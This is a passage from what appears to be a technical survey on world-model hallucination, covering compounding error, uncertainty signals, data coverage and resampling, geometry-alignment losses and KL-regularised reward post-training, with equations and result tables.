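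after $H$ steps from a correct start, or $H\epsilon$ if $L = 1$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the growth as roughly $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ and credits the analysis to Asadi and colleagues (2018).

Suppose a model predicts a rolling ball's position with an error of up to 1 centimetre per step. The table shows the largest possible error, in centimetres, for three values of $L$.

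| Where the ball rolls | $L$ | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the bottom of a bowl | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Across a flat table | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Off the crest of a ridge | 1.2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 26.0 | 186.7 |

The one-step error is the same in every row, so a low one-step loss is a poor guide to error over a long rollout. The values are worst cases, in which every new error adds to the old ones. But the formula keeps $\epsilon$ fixed, and $\epsilon$ may rise as the rollout moves away from the training data.

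A world model can hallucinate without drifting gradually. In Pong, if the model wrongly predicts that the ball is back in play, it may still correctly predict how that ball would move for the rest of the point. The frames stay sharp and the movement obeys the rules, but the score and the ball's position are wrong from then on.

Some long-range error occurs even when a model isn't fed its own predictions. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a world model for quadcopters, separates this error from the error added by feeding predictions back. It uses a compounding ratio, which divides the error of a free-running rollout by the error the model makes when it receives the true history at each step. A ratio above 1 means that feeding predictions back adds error.

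One remedy for compounding error is to predict several steps at once. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that a model of this kind outperformed one-step models by 44 per cent on a set of simulated walking and running tasks. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several remedies have helped, but none eliminates the error.

### Warning signals that need no labels

The tests for ignored actions and divergence require the real future, which a planner doesn't have, and the test for perceptual hallucination checks real frames rather than predicted ones. Hansen and Wang therefore propose three signals that require only the model, without labels or further training.

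The round-trip residual takes the predicted latent $\hat z$, decodes it into a frame and encodes that frame again:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

The idea is that a latent unlike those the encoder normally produces will come back changed.

Flow instability tracks the steps in which the model removes noise. At step $k$ of $K$, the model has an estimate $\hat x^{(k)}$ of the clean latent. If the history and the action determine the next frame, this estimate should settle early. The signal is its average movement over the second half of the steps:

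$$u_f = \text{average of } \lVert \hat x^{(k)} - \hat x^{(k-1)} \rVert \text{ over } k > K/2$$

Inter-seed variance repeats the prediction $N$ times with the same history and action but different starting noise:

$$u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average prediction. A wide spread suggests that the random noise is settling what the history and action should have settled.

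All three signals also rise when a lot is moving in the scene. To correct for this, the researchers divide each signal by $m$, the typical change in the latent from one step to the next. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, the rank correlation between each corrected signal and $\Delta$PSNR had a magnitude of about 0.80, with higher signals indicating worse rollouts.

They also tested how well each signal identifies the tasks on which the model fails. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a failing case above a sound one, where 0.5 is chance.

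| Signal | Action ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion $m$ alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone detects divergence almost as well as the proposed signals, probably because a repeated frame is hard to beat when little moves, so quiet tasks count as divergent more often. Dividing by $m$ also raises the signals on quiet tasks. This may account for part of the agreement, but not all of it, since flow instability still reached 0.854 without that division. The signals more clearly outperform motion at detecting ignored actions.

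Some hallucinations should escape these signals. If the encoder replaces an unknown maze with a familiar one, the false maze should come through the round trip with little change. If every noise seed leads to the same false doorway, the variance is zero. But the corrected residual was still about three times as high on unseen tasks as on seen ones (3.86 against 1.33), perhaps because few false scenes are clean copies of training scenes. A strong correlation across thousands of clips also does not show whether the model is well calibrated on any one of them.

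### Locating the error within a frame

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) looks for the parts of a latent that are wrong. It studies DINO-WM, a frozen latent predictor that represents each frame as 196 tokens, one per image patch, on two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. It defines a predicted state as hallucinated if the true dynamics could not produce it from the current state and action. The state may be unreachable under any action, as when an agent has passed through a wall, or reachable only under a different action.

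*MEND* trains a second network on real transitions. The researchers add noise of scale $\sigma$ to the true next latent, and the network learns the direction back towards the clean one. In this way it estimates the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a next state given the current one:

$$s(\tilde z \mid z_t) \approx \nabla_{\tilde z} \log q_\sigma(\tilde z \mid z_t)$$

The score assigns a vector to each token in a prediction. The total length of these vectors measures how implausible the prediction is, and the longest ones mark the suspect patches. Moving the prediction a small step along the vectors serves as a correction.

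The errors became more concentrated as the rollout went on. The most suspicious fifth of the tokens accounted for about a third of the total error after one step, and more than 80 per cent deep in a rollout.

| Test | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC, chance 0.50) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Detection by a simple Gaussian baseline | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Localisation (area under the precision-recall curve, chance 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
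| Change in latent error after one correction | −6.4% | −3.0% |

Detection is useful but far from reliable, especially on PointMaze. Alrasheed and colleagues labelled a prediction incorrect if its error was above the median, so half the predictions were always labelled incorrect. The detection scores therefore measure how well the method separates larger errors from smaller ones. Localisation worked better on PointMaze, where the agent occupies only a few patches, and hardly worsened as the rollout went on.

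The correction improved nearly every single-step prediction, but only slightly. On Wall, the average error per token grew from 1.77 at the first step of a rollout to 2.83 at the ninth, much more slowly than it could in the worst case, even in a stable system. Applying the correction at every step reduced the error by 8.2 per cent at the first step but by only 3.5 per cent at the ninth. The correction can't fix a prediction that has moved from the true state to another valid one, because the score points towards valid states in general, not specifically towards the true one. Alrasheed and colleagues have not tested whether the correction improves control.

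The same limit applies when the model ignores an action. If the camera is told to turn and the model keeps showing the table, the predicted view is still reachable, so *MEND* has no basis for flagging it. The researchers also tried a detector that infers the action from the predicted change and compares it with the real command, but it scored 0.49, no better than chance. They suggest that even false predictions usually matched the command because the world model had received it as an input.

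### Missing data as the explanation

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination stem from a lack of data coverage. In their view, the encoder fails on scenes it has rarely processed, the dynamics model ignores actions that seldom vary in a given state, and rollouts diverge when they pass through states that are rare in the recordings. Maps of four tasks support this explanation because they show the highest round-trip residuals where data is sparse, mostly near the edges of the area agents visited.

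Their detection results give the claim weaker support. Distance to the nearest data predicts divergence only moderately, at 0.731, and the number of frames per task hardly predicts it. A task can have plenty of footage and still lack the relevant situation. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched a simulated block-pushing task for valid starting conditions from which a world model predicts badly. Conditions one small change away from the worst ones averaged 1.25 on a measure of the largest errors, compared with at most 0.61 around control conditions, so the failures formed small regions rather than isolated points. The study did not test whether training data was missing in those regions.

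In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of coverage more directly. In their recordings, a simulated or real robot usually took a default action, and they varied the share of clips in which it did something else. They then let a planner choose actions using a world model trained on those clips. They measured regret, the loss compared with the best available action, on a scale where 0 is the best action and 1 is a random one. Average regret over four tasks fell from 0.69 when 0.5 per cent of clips departed from the default to 0.26 at 5 per cent and 0.13 at 25 per cent.

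Their analysis explains why average error can conceal the problem. For a planner $\pi$ and recordings made by a policy $\pi_b$, they define the weight

$$\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}$$

If the planner always chooses an action that appears in one of every 200 recorded cases, the weight is 200. Kim and colleagues bound regret by two terms. The first is the model's average error on the recordings multiplied by the difference in weights between the best planner and the actual one. The second is the predicted benefit that the planner gives up by not choosing the best action. The bound therefore allows large regret when the best action is rare, even if the average error is small.

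Coverage is unlikely to be the only cause, because Subramanian's simulator drew a new command every three observations, so the recordings contained varied actions. Yet when two commands led to clearly different images, the typical change in the model's prediction was only about 0.5 per cent of the change in the true latent in one training run and 2 per cent in another. The model responded much more to its input state, where a change of matching size moved the prediction 190 and 53 times as much, respectively, as the change of action did. The commands had tiny physical effects, and a model may gain little from learning them. The model was also very small, with fewer than a million parameters.

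The training objective can also contribute to false predictions. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that some latent predictors learn to match the output of a target encoder whose input trajectory already includes the action's effect. The predictor can then match the target without using the action input.

Nam and colleagues agree that coverage matters but argue that covering every combination of state and action is neither realistic nor necessary. They trained models on expert demonstrations and tested them on new goals that recombined familiar states and actions. For example, a model trained on pushing a block had to predict an agent avoiding it. Some models received the simulator's true state instead of images, which ruled out perceptual errors. Their planning held up or improved when the agent moved freely but got worse on every task that required precise contact with an object. On those tasks,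 errors in the predicted trajectory often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

This fits a narrower version of the coverage account. In free space, the effect of a step to the left doesn't depend on where the block is, so a model can reuse what it learned about that step in combinations of positions that weren't in its training data. When the agent touches the block, the effect depends on both positions. Nam and colleagues conclude that the data must cover the few variables that determine each effect, and that the model must learn those effects instead of the expert's habits. *CAER* (2026) has a related aim and gives more weight in the training loss to the regions the action affects.

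### Resampling and collecting data

If missing data causes hallucination, changing the data should reduce it. Hansen and Wang first changed only how often training used each task. Because Atari games have long episodes and some manipulation tasks have very short ones, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26 per cent of the frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7 per cent. They continued training, sampling every task with equal probability. On held-out clips, the rollout gain rose by 0.88 dB, or about 18 per cent less squared pixel error, and the action-shuffle ratio rose by 0.29. Resampling only the dynamics model's training data produced most of both improvements.

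Resampling can only emphasise what the recordings contain. In a simulated block-pushing task, Kim and colleagues gave rare actions more weight, which lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when 5 per cent of clips departed from the default. When only 0.5 per cent did, reweighting made no difference and regret stayed above 0.7. Reweighting did help at 0.5 per cent on two of their other tasks, so the point at which it stops working depends on the task.

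For each of the ten unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories from each data source. One source was a curiosity method based on their own warning signal, the corrected round-trip residual. In this method, the world model imagines several candidate trajectories, and the agent carries out the one with the highest residual, which leads it to places where the model is likely to be wrong. They then trained the encoder, decoder and dynamics model further on data from each source, and a planner used the resulting model to choose actions.

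| Source of new data | Rollout gain (dB) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Curiosity-driven data collection closed more than half of the gap between using no new data and using expert or human data, and it didn't require anyone who could do the task. Most of the improvement in the video depended on training the encoder and decoder. When the researchers kept these fixed and trained only the dynamics model on random data, the rollout gain stayed at −11.3 dB, far below that of a frozen picture. Training the dynamics model further can't correct a scene that the encoder has already got wrong.

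Better video prediction did not always improve planning. Data from random actions improved the rollout gain by about 15 dB, yet the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang suggest that success depends on accuracy in the narrow set of states that lead to the goal, which random actions seldom reach. The planner's starting point may also matter, because it begins its search from a policy trained to imitate recorded actions. If the new data also trained that policy, expert data would have given the planner a better starting point than random data, regardless of their effect on the world model. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between data sources mean little.

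Other studies have also found that more accurate video predictions do not reliably lead to better decisions. Kim and colleagues found that, among decisions made with the same model, the PSNR of the predicted video had almost no correlation with regret (about −0.03). Nam and colleagues found that on a new navigation goal, predictions from image-based models became more accurate while planning became worse. A gain in rollout PSNR is therefore weak evidence that a model makes fewer of the false predictions that affect planning.

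The model's own uncertainty may also be a poor guide to what data to collect. With very low coverage and a budget of 300 new clips, Kim and colleagues reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29 by collecting the actions that the recordings lacked. Collecting where the model was most uncertain gave 0.38, the same as collecting more of the original kind of data. Generators can be confident in regions where they have no data, and an uncertainty signal will miss those regions. A different signal, such as the round-trip residual, might do better, but this experiment favours choosing clips by counting what is missing from the data rather than by using the model's uncertainty.

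Hansen and Wang tested only one model size, only in simulation, and did not compare their data remedies with post-training on a reward. Some evidence from larger models and real machines has appeared since. Kim and colleagues report that their measure of coverage and model error also separates good decisions from bad ones in a pretrained video generator with 2 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues tested released robot world models on a physical arm. One model, after further training on successful demonstrations only, predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure for 65 of 71 action sequences that had actually failed to pick up and place a cup. To correct this, the researchers altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by releasing the cup early, ran the altered sequences, and trained the model on the results. On new demonstrations, the corrected model made success-like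 predictions for 10 of 30 failing action sequences, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained only on more successes. Three people judged 15 of the predictions without knowing which model had made them. They saw success in 8 before the correction and in none after it.

The kind of failure in the data mattered more than the number of failures. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared 140 altered demonstrations with 140 failures from a robot policy acting on its own. The model rated successful actions higher than failing ones by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and by 0.014 with the policy's failures. An altered demonstration follows the original until the change, so the data show two outcomes from the same situation. A model needs this contrast to learn that the action matters. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared beginning may not fully explain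 the result.

After the correction, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38 per cent of successful actions on the simulated tasks that supplied the altered demonstrations, up from 31 per cent. On one set of longer tasks without such data, it still could not distinguish success from failure. Using the corrected model to choose the best of several candidate actions did not clearly improve control. In one simulated kitchen, a version trained on altered grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the original model.

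## Training internal features to carry geometry

Besides collecting better data, developers can change the training objective by adding a loss on the model's internal features, the vectors the network computes for each patch of each frame on the way to its output. In a video generator, this loss is meant to make the features describe the 3D scene. For a latent predictor, the goal is usually a latent space that makes prediction and planning easier.

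### Depth in a generator's features

In *Geometry Forcing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first probed DFoT, a video diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise) trained on video without depth data. They froze the model and trained a depth head, a small network that turns DFoT's internal features into a depth map for each frame. The resulting maps did not form a meaningful 3D scene.

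The evidence for this is a visual comparison whose setup favours the improved model. The researchers trained DFoT's depth head from scratch for 2,500 steps, but for the improved model they used the fully trained depth head of the 3D foundation model that had supplied its training targets.

Other generators trained on ordinary video do contain a lot of geometry. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a larger probe that compares four frames at once. On DL3DV, a dataset of large, cluttered scenes, the average error in the position of 3D points, in scaled units, was 1.05 with features from the generator WAN2.1-14B, 1.75 with the older CogVideoX, and 1.38 with Fast3R, a network trained specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes. The probe alone does not explain these results, because the error was 2.81 with features from DINOv2, an image network that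 processes each frame separately. The best features came from the middle layers at a fairly low noise level, so a probe applied to other layers or noise levels could miss them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalAlign*, found that the video generator Wan2.2 computes the camera's movement and then partly loses it. A linear probe read the movement from the change in features between frames. They also removed, shuffled, replaced or inserted this information and compared the effect on the video with that of random edits of the same size. Both the probe's accuracy and the edits' effect rose through the layers and then fell in the last few, and they followed the same pattern over the denoising steps.

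### Copying the features of a 3D foundation model

The target in *Geometry Forcing* comes from a 3D foundation model called VGGT. Some of its layers compare patches within a frame, and others compare patches across frames. Each training step works as follows:

1. The frozen VGGT processes 16 frames of a recorded clip. The features from all its layers become the target, $y_{\ell,n,p}$ for layer $\ell$, frame $n$ and patch $p$.
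2. DFoT processes a noisy version of the same clip, and the researchers take its features $h_{n,p}$ from the third of its seven blocks.
3. A small network $f$, the projector, converts $h$ to the shape of the target.
4. Two losses compare the result with the target, and training adjusts DFoT to reduce them along with its usual loss.

The angular loss rewards features that point in the same direction as the target:

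$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{angular}} = -\,\text{average of } \cos\big(y_{\ell,n,p},\, f(h_{n,p})\big) \text{ over } \ell, n, p$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, since $\cos(y, f(h)) = \cos(2y, f(h))$. If VGGT stores part of what it has worked out about the scene in the length of a vector, this loss does not transfer it. The scale loss is meant to recover that part. It first shrinks or stretches the projected feature to length one, then uses a second small network $g$ to predict the whole target, including its length:

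$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scale}} = \text{average of } \left\lVert g\!\left(\frac{f(h_{n,p})}{\lVert f(h_{n,p})\rVert}\right) - y_{\ell,n,p} \right\rVert^2$$

"Scale" here means the length of a feature vector, which does not necessarily correspond to the size of anything in the room. The full objective adds both terms to the flow-matching loss, with weights of 0.5 and 0.05.

A plain squared error between $f(h)$ and $y$ would match length as well as direction, but it made the generated videos much worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that it changes the size of DFoT's features, which disrupts the later layers. They measured video quality with Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos; lower is better. On 256-frame videos, FVD was 364 for the original DFoT, 1,648 with the squared error, 253 with the angular loss alone and 243 with both losses, so most of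 the gain comes from matching direction.

### Gains in consistency and in accuracy

The main experiment used RealEstate10K, a dataset of property videos with camera poses. The model received the first frame and the camera's path, and generated the remaining frames. The table shows the results for 256 frames. REPA aligns the model's features with those of DINOv2, which has no 3D training. VideoREPA matches the relations among features.

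| Measure | DFoT | REPA | VideoREPA | Geometry Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 364 | 297 | 455 | 243 |
| PSNR against the recording, in dB (higher is better) | 11.40 | 11.51 | 11.50 | 11.87 |
| Reprojection error (lower is better) | 0.3575 | 0.3337 | 0.3823 | 0.3337 |
| Revisit error (lower is better) | 297 | 315 | 190 | 272 |

Of these measures, only PSNR compares each video with its own recording, and it is the closest to geometric accuracy. The gain of 0.47 dB means about 10 per cent less squared error. Over 16 frames, where the first image determines more of what follows, Geometry Forcing raised PSNR from 14.4 to 14.7 dB, while both other methods reached 15.2 dB. Geometry Forcing did best at both lengths on LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference from the recording. These results are evidence of lower prediction error, but the gain is much smaller than the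 one-third fall in FVD suggests.

Reprojection error measures how far apart matching points are after a separate program reconstructs the scene from the generated frames. DINOv2 alignment reduced this error exactly as much as VGGT alignment did, and it achieved more than half of VGGT alignment's improvement in FVD. Wu and colleagues point out that the two targets overlap, because DINOv2's features contain some depth information and VGGT takes them as input. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the whole gain to 3D knowledge.

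The revisit test turns the camera through a full circle and compares the last frame with the first. VideoREPA did best, but human raters gave it the lowest score for following the camera path, 3.31 out of 5, compared with 4.40 for Geometry Forcing and 3.56 for the original model. VideoREPA's camera may not have completed the turn. Raters also scored Geometry Forcing much higher than the original for object consistency, 4.44 against 2.73, though this rating doesn't measure accuracy.

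The researchers applied the method to an action-conditioned Minecraft model, and its FVD over 16 frames fell from 216 to 205. They did not report whether the generated frames followed the commands more closely.

One of the ablations, which each change a single part of the method, may be unreliable. The researchers report the same six figures for aligning the last three layers as for a different method that gives the model rendered images of a reconstructed scene, so one set is probably a copying error. Other work does support aligning the middle layers. *LAWM-3D* (2026), which aligns the encoder of a robot world model with VGGT, got the best results from layers 6 to 11 and worse results from shallower and deeper layers.

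### Effects on robot control

Zhu and colleagues aligned Wan2.2 at the layers and noise levels where information about camera movement faded fastest. A 3D foundation model supplies the alignment target, which describes the change between two frames and so leaves out most of the static scene. A second loss compares the camera movement decoded from the features with the poses in the dataset. Reprojection error fell by 22.6 per cent. A robot policy built on the aligned model succeeded on 54.2 per cent of simulated household tasks, up from 43.5 per cent.

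This policy predicts actions directly from what the cameras have recorded, without generating any video when it runs. The result therefore shows that the features became more useful for choosing actions, but not whether the generator's predictions of the future became more accurate.

Gains can also depend more on how the features are matched than on which network supplies them. *Relational Geometry Forcing for World Action Models* (2026) tested alignment on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Matching VGGT's features one by one raised success from 97.60 to 97.90 per cent, but extending this to the features used for actions lowered it to 97.55. Matching the relations among features gave 98.65 per cent with VGGT and 98.35 with DINOv2. Success rates this high leave little room to measure an improvement.

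### Errors inherited from the teacher

VGGT's features are estimates, so a perfect alignment loss means only that the generator agrees with VGGT. Write the target as $y = y^* + e$, where $y^*$ is what a perfect teacher would supply and $e$ is the error. A network that minimises squared error learns the average target for a given input:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[y^* \mid h] + \mathbb{E}[e \mid h]$$

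Systematic errors don't average out the way random ones do. Suppose VGGT always gives a glass tabletop the depth of the floor beneath it. The alignment loss would then train the generator to represent a floor where there is a table, and only the ordinary video loss would counteract this.

Wu and colleagues show output from an aligned model in which a reflective glass table disappears and reappears between frames. This example doesn't show whether VGGT or the generator causes the error. They also warn that VGGT was trained mainly on static scenes, which limits the method in scenes with moving objects.

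Which teacher works better depends on the metric. With Pi3, another 3D foundation model, reprojection error fell further than with VGGT, to 0.3171. But FVD was worse, at 309 instead of 243, and revisit error, at 303, was slightly worse than without alignment.

Shared teachers also weaken the evidence from probes. VGGT supplied the depth labels for the *Geometry Forcing* probe and the labels that Huang and colleagues used, so both studies measure agreement with VGGT and cannot detect VGGT's errors. The same concern applies when a 3D foundation model scores finished videos as a reward.

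Independent data can limit the problem. The camera poses in *CausalAlign* give the model a second source of information about movement, though not about depth. *GeoWorld* (2025), a method for generating 3D scenes, runs VGGT on both the generated video and the recorded one and penalises the difference between the two sets of features. The recording serves as the reference, and an error that VGGT makes equally on both videos cancels out. The method still cannot correct anything that VGGT fails to detect in either video.

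The gains from training for geometry can also fail to carry over to other kinds of scenes. Huang and colleagues compared CogVideoX with Aether, a version fine-tuned on 3D objectives. Aether's features gave more accurate 3D points on large scenes, with an error of 1.57 against CogVideoX's 1.75, but slightly less accurate points on videos of single objects.

### Two meanings of geometry

In all the methods described so far, "geometry" means the 3D shape of the scene. Papers on latent predictors often use the word for the arrangement of the latent space, that is, how close the latents of different states are to each other.

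An encoder can preserve information about position without preserving distances. It could give every position in a room an arbitrary code, as the orbit model did with its 7,000 unrelated coordinate bins. A lookup table would then recover the exact position, although neighbouring positions would have unrelated latents. Distances between latents could also closely track a robot's progress across the room while the latents contained nothing about the red chair.

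A second paper called *GeoWorld* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this other sense. It starts from V-JEPA 2, a latent predictor trained on video, and moves its latents into hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of possible futures also grows exponentially, since a choice of $B$ actions at each step gives $B^d$ action sequences of length $d$. These sequences form a tree, which fits more easily into hyperbolic space than into flat space.

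The method maps each latent $s$ to a point inside a ball:

$$s_H = \tanh(\sqrt{c}\,\lVert s\rVert)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{c}\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

Here $c$ sets the strength of the curvature. The distance between two points $u$ and $v$ is

$$d_H(u,v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\text{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2c\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-c\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-c\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The denominator shrinks near the edge of the ball, so the same change in coordinates gives a larger distance there. The model first learns to minimise this distance between its predicted latents and the real ones, one and two steps ahead. A second stage, which Zhang and colleagues call geometric reinforcement learning, minimises it over longer sequences. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result lies closest to the goal.

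The test uses instructional videos. The model sees a clip of the start and a clip of the goal, and has to name the steps between them, such as removing an old memory chip and installing a new one. It succeeds only if its sequence matches the annotated one exactly. The table gives success rates in per cent on the CrossTask dataset.

| Training | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
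| V-JEPA 2 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 23.2 | 16.9 | 5.0 |
| Second stage only, flat space | 50.3 | 35.5 | 23.9 | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| Second stage only, hyperbolic space | 51.0 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 13.1 |
| Both stages, hyperbolic space | 51.7 | 37.0 | 24.8 | 18.3 | 13.8 |

The large gain at eight steps comes mostly from training on longer sequences, since flat space already reaches 12.7 per cent. Curvature adds less than one percentage point at every length.

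The second stage also includes a penalty for breaking the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct path is never longer than a detour. Hyperbolic distance always satisfies this rule, so the penalty as published is always zero. Yet the reported success rate at three steps was 51.7 per cent with the penalty and 50.5 per cent without it. Either the code differs from the formula, or variation between runs is nearly as large as the whole gain over V-JEPA 2.

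Results from other hyperbolic models are also a reason for caution about crediting curvature. When $\sqrt{c}\,\lVert s\rVert$ is small, $\tanh$ hardly changes its input, and the space is almost flat. At 0.25, the mapping shortens a latent by only 2 per cent. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) found that hyperbolic vision-language models operated at about 0.2 to 0.3, even after the researchers relaxed a limit on the curvature. In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026), flat versions of such models scored about the same as the curved ones.

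Curvature may matter more for agents that pursue goals, but the best curvature varies. *ProWorld* (2026), a hyperbolic world model, reached its goals 78 per cent of the time with $c = 1$ and 68 per cent with $c = 0.1$. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) found no curvature that worked best on every task, and on two tasks a Euclidean agent outperformed the hyperbolic agent at its default setting.

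### Latent geometry and rollout error

*Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares predicted scenes with real ones, which none of the CrossTask results does. It uses two fixed mazes and a fixed Minecraft map, where the same start and the same actions always lead to the same images, so any difference between the predicted and true images is an error.

Xia and colleagues first built a model that used the true position and heading, $(x, y, \theta)$, as its latent. Its error stayed near zero over long rollouts. A model with the same architecture but an ordinary learned latent accumulated error quickly, and in one rollout it showed walls of a single colour for thousands of frames. The researchers think that training on reconstruction gives similar latents to walls that look alike, however far apart they are, so the dynamics model can jump from one to another, which they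 call teleporting.

Their remedy changes the encoder in two ways. It receives several recent frames, because one image of a wall may fit several places. It also has two extra losses, which act on a projection $p$ of each latent, scaled to length one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{slow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert \;\;\text{(same trajectory)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2} \;\;\text{(different trajectories)}$$

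The first pulls together the latents of frames from the same short stretch of a trajectory. The second spreads out the latents of frames from different trajectories, which stops the encoder from giving every frame the same latent.

Over 63 steps, this lowered the error against the true frames for all three dynamics models tested. The squared error of a probe for position and heading also fell, from 0.106 to 0.058 in the larger maze. The benefit depended on the dynamics model. On structural similarity to the true frames, where 1 is a perfect match, one model's score rose from 0.598 to 0.754 and another's only from 0.8367 to 0.8369. In a small extra test on Atari, PSNR rose by 3.5 dB in Breakout and 0.5 dB in Asterix.

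These experiments give the most direct evidence that better features can reduce false predictions, because the predictions are checked against the real maze. It is less clear whether geometry is the reason. The true coordinates given to the first model are tidily arranged, but they also contain information that a single image often lacks. The improved encoder uses more frames as well as new losses, so either could explain its advantage over the ordinary encoder. It still performs much worse than the model with true coordinates.

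### Smooth latents that lose an object

A well-arranged latent space can leave out important information. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, using latent predictors that plan by reducing the distance to a goal latent. Many such models hold the target latent fixed during each update. Training then does little to make the encoder place consecutive states on a smooth path, so latent distance becomes a poor guide for planning toward faraway goals.

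The first alternative, SVReg, lets the target change along with the encoder, so training favours latents that are easy to predict. To stop all latents from becoming identical, it requires them to vary by a minimum amount along random directions. On hard goals in a medium-sized maze, planning success rose from 71.6 to 81.3 per cent.

The same pressure can remove an object. Consider one quantity in the scene, such as the position of a block:

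$$s_{t+1} = \varphi s_t + \kappa a_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\varphi$ is how much of the quantity carries over to the next step, $\kappa$ is the effect of the action, and $\epsilon_t$ is what the model can't predict. The action explains most of a robot arm's movement because the arm responds to every command, but it explains little of a block's movement because the block rests until the arm touches it. If the latent is too small to hold both, the model can reduce its loss by encoding the arm and leaving out the block. In a simplified simulation, the latent failed to encode the object in about half of the training runs with SVReg.

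To keep such objects in the latent, Ren and colleagues reserve a small part of it for things that change slowly. They also make the predictor copy the current latent by default and learn only the change, so the predicted change for an object at rest is zero. The revised method had the highest planning success on hard maze goals, reaching, and two tasks that involve moving an object. Xia and colleagues apply their slowness loss to the whole latent, but their mazes contain no objects to push, so they did not test whether the latent loses such objects.

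Successful planning is still only indirect evidence that a world model predicts accurately. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that none of the latent world models they studied solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment's dynamics, and concluded that the models' representations and learned dynamics both need improvement.

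## Rewards computed from recorded outcomes

A loss on internal features affects predictions only indirectly. Developers can also score the finished prediction against a recording of what happened after the same actions, and train the model to raise that score. Because the recording is ground truth, a higher score should mean fewer false predictions, as long as the score measures the part of the scene that matters.

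### The objective and its optimum

For a given history and sequence of actions, let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to a prediction $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the reward. Post-training looks for the distribution $p$ with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

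The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows as the new model favours predictions that were unlikely under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, if a single prediction has the highest reward, the best distribution puts all its probability on that prediction, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With the penalty, the optimum is

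$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *DreOPD* (2026) gives a short proof for flow-matching models, which rewrites the objective as

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $p = p^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, starts from the same formula.

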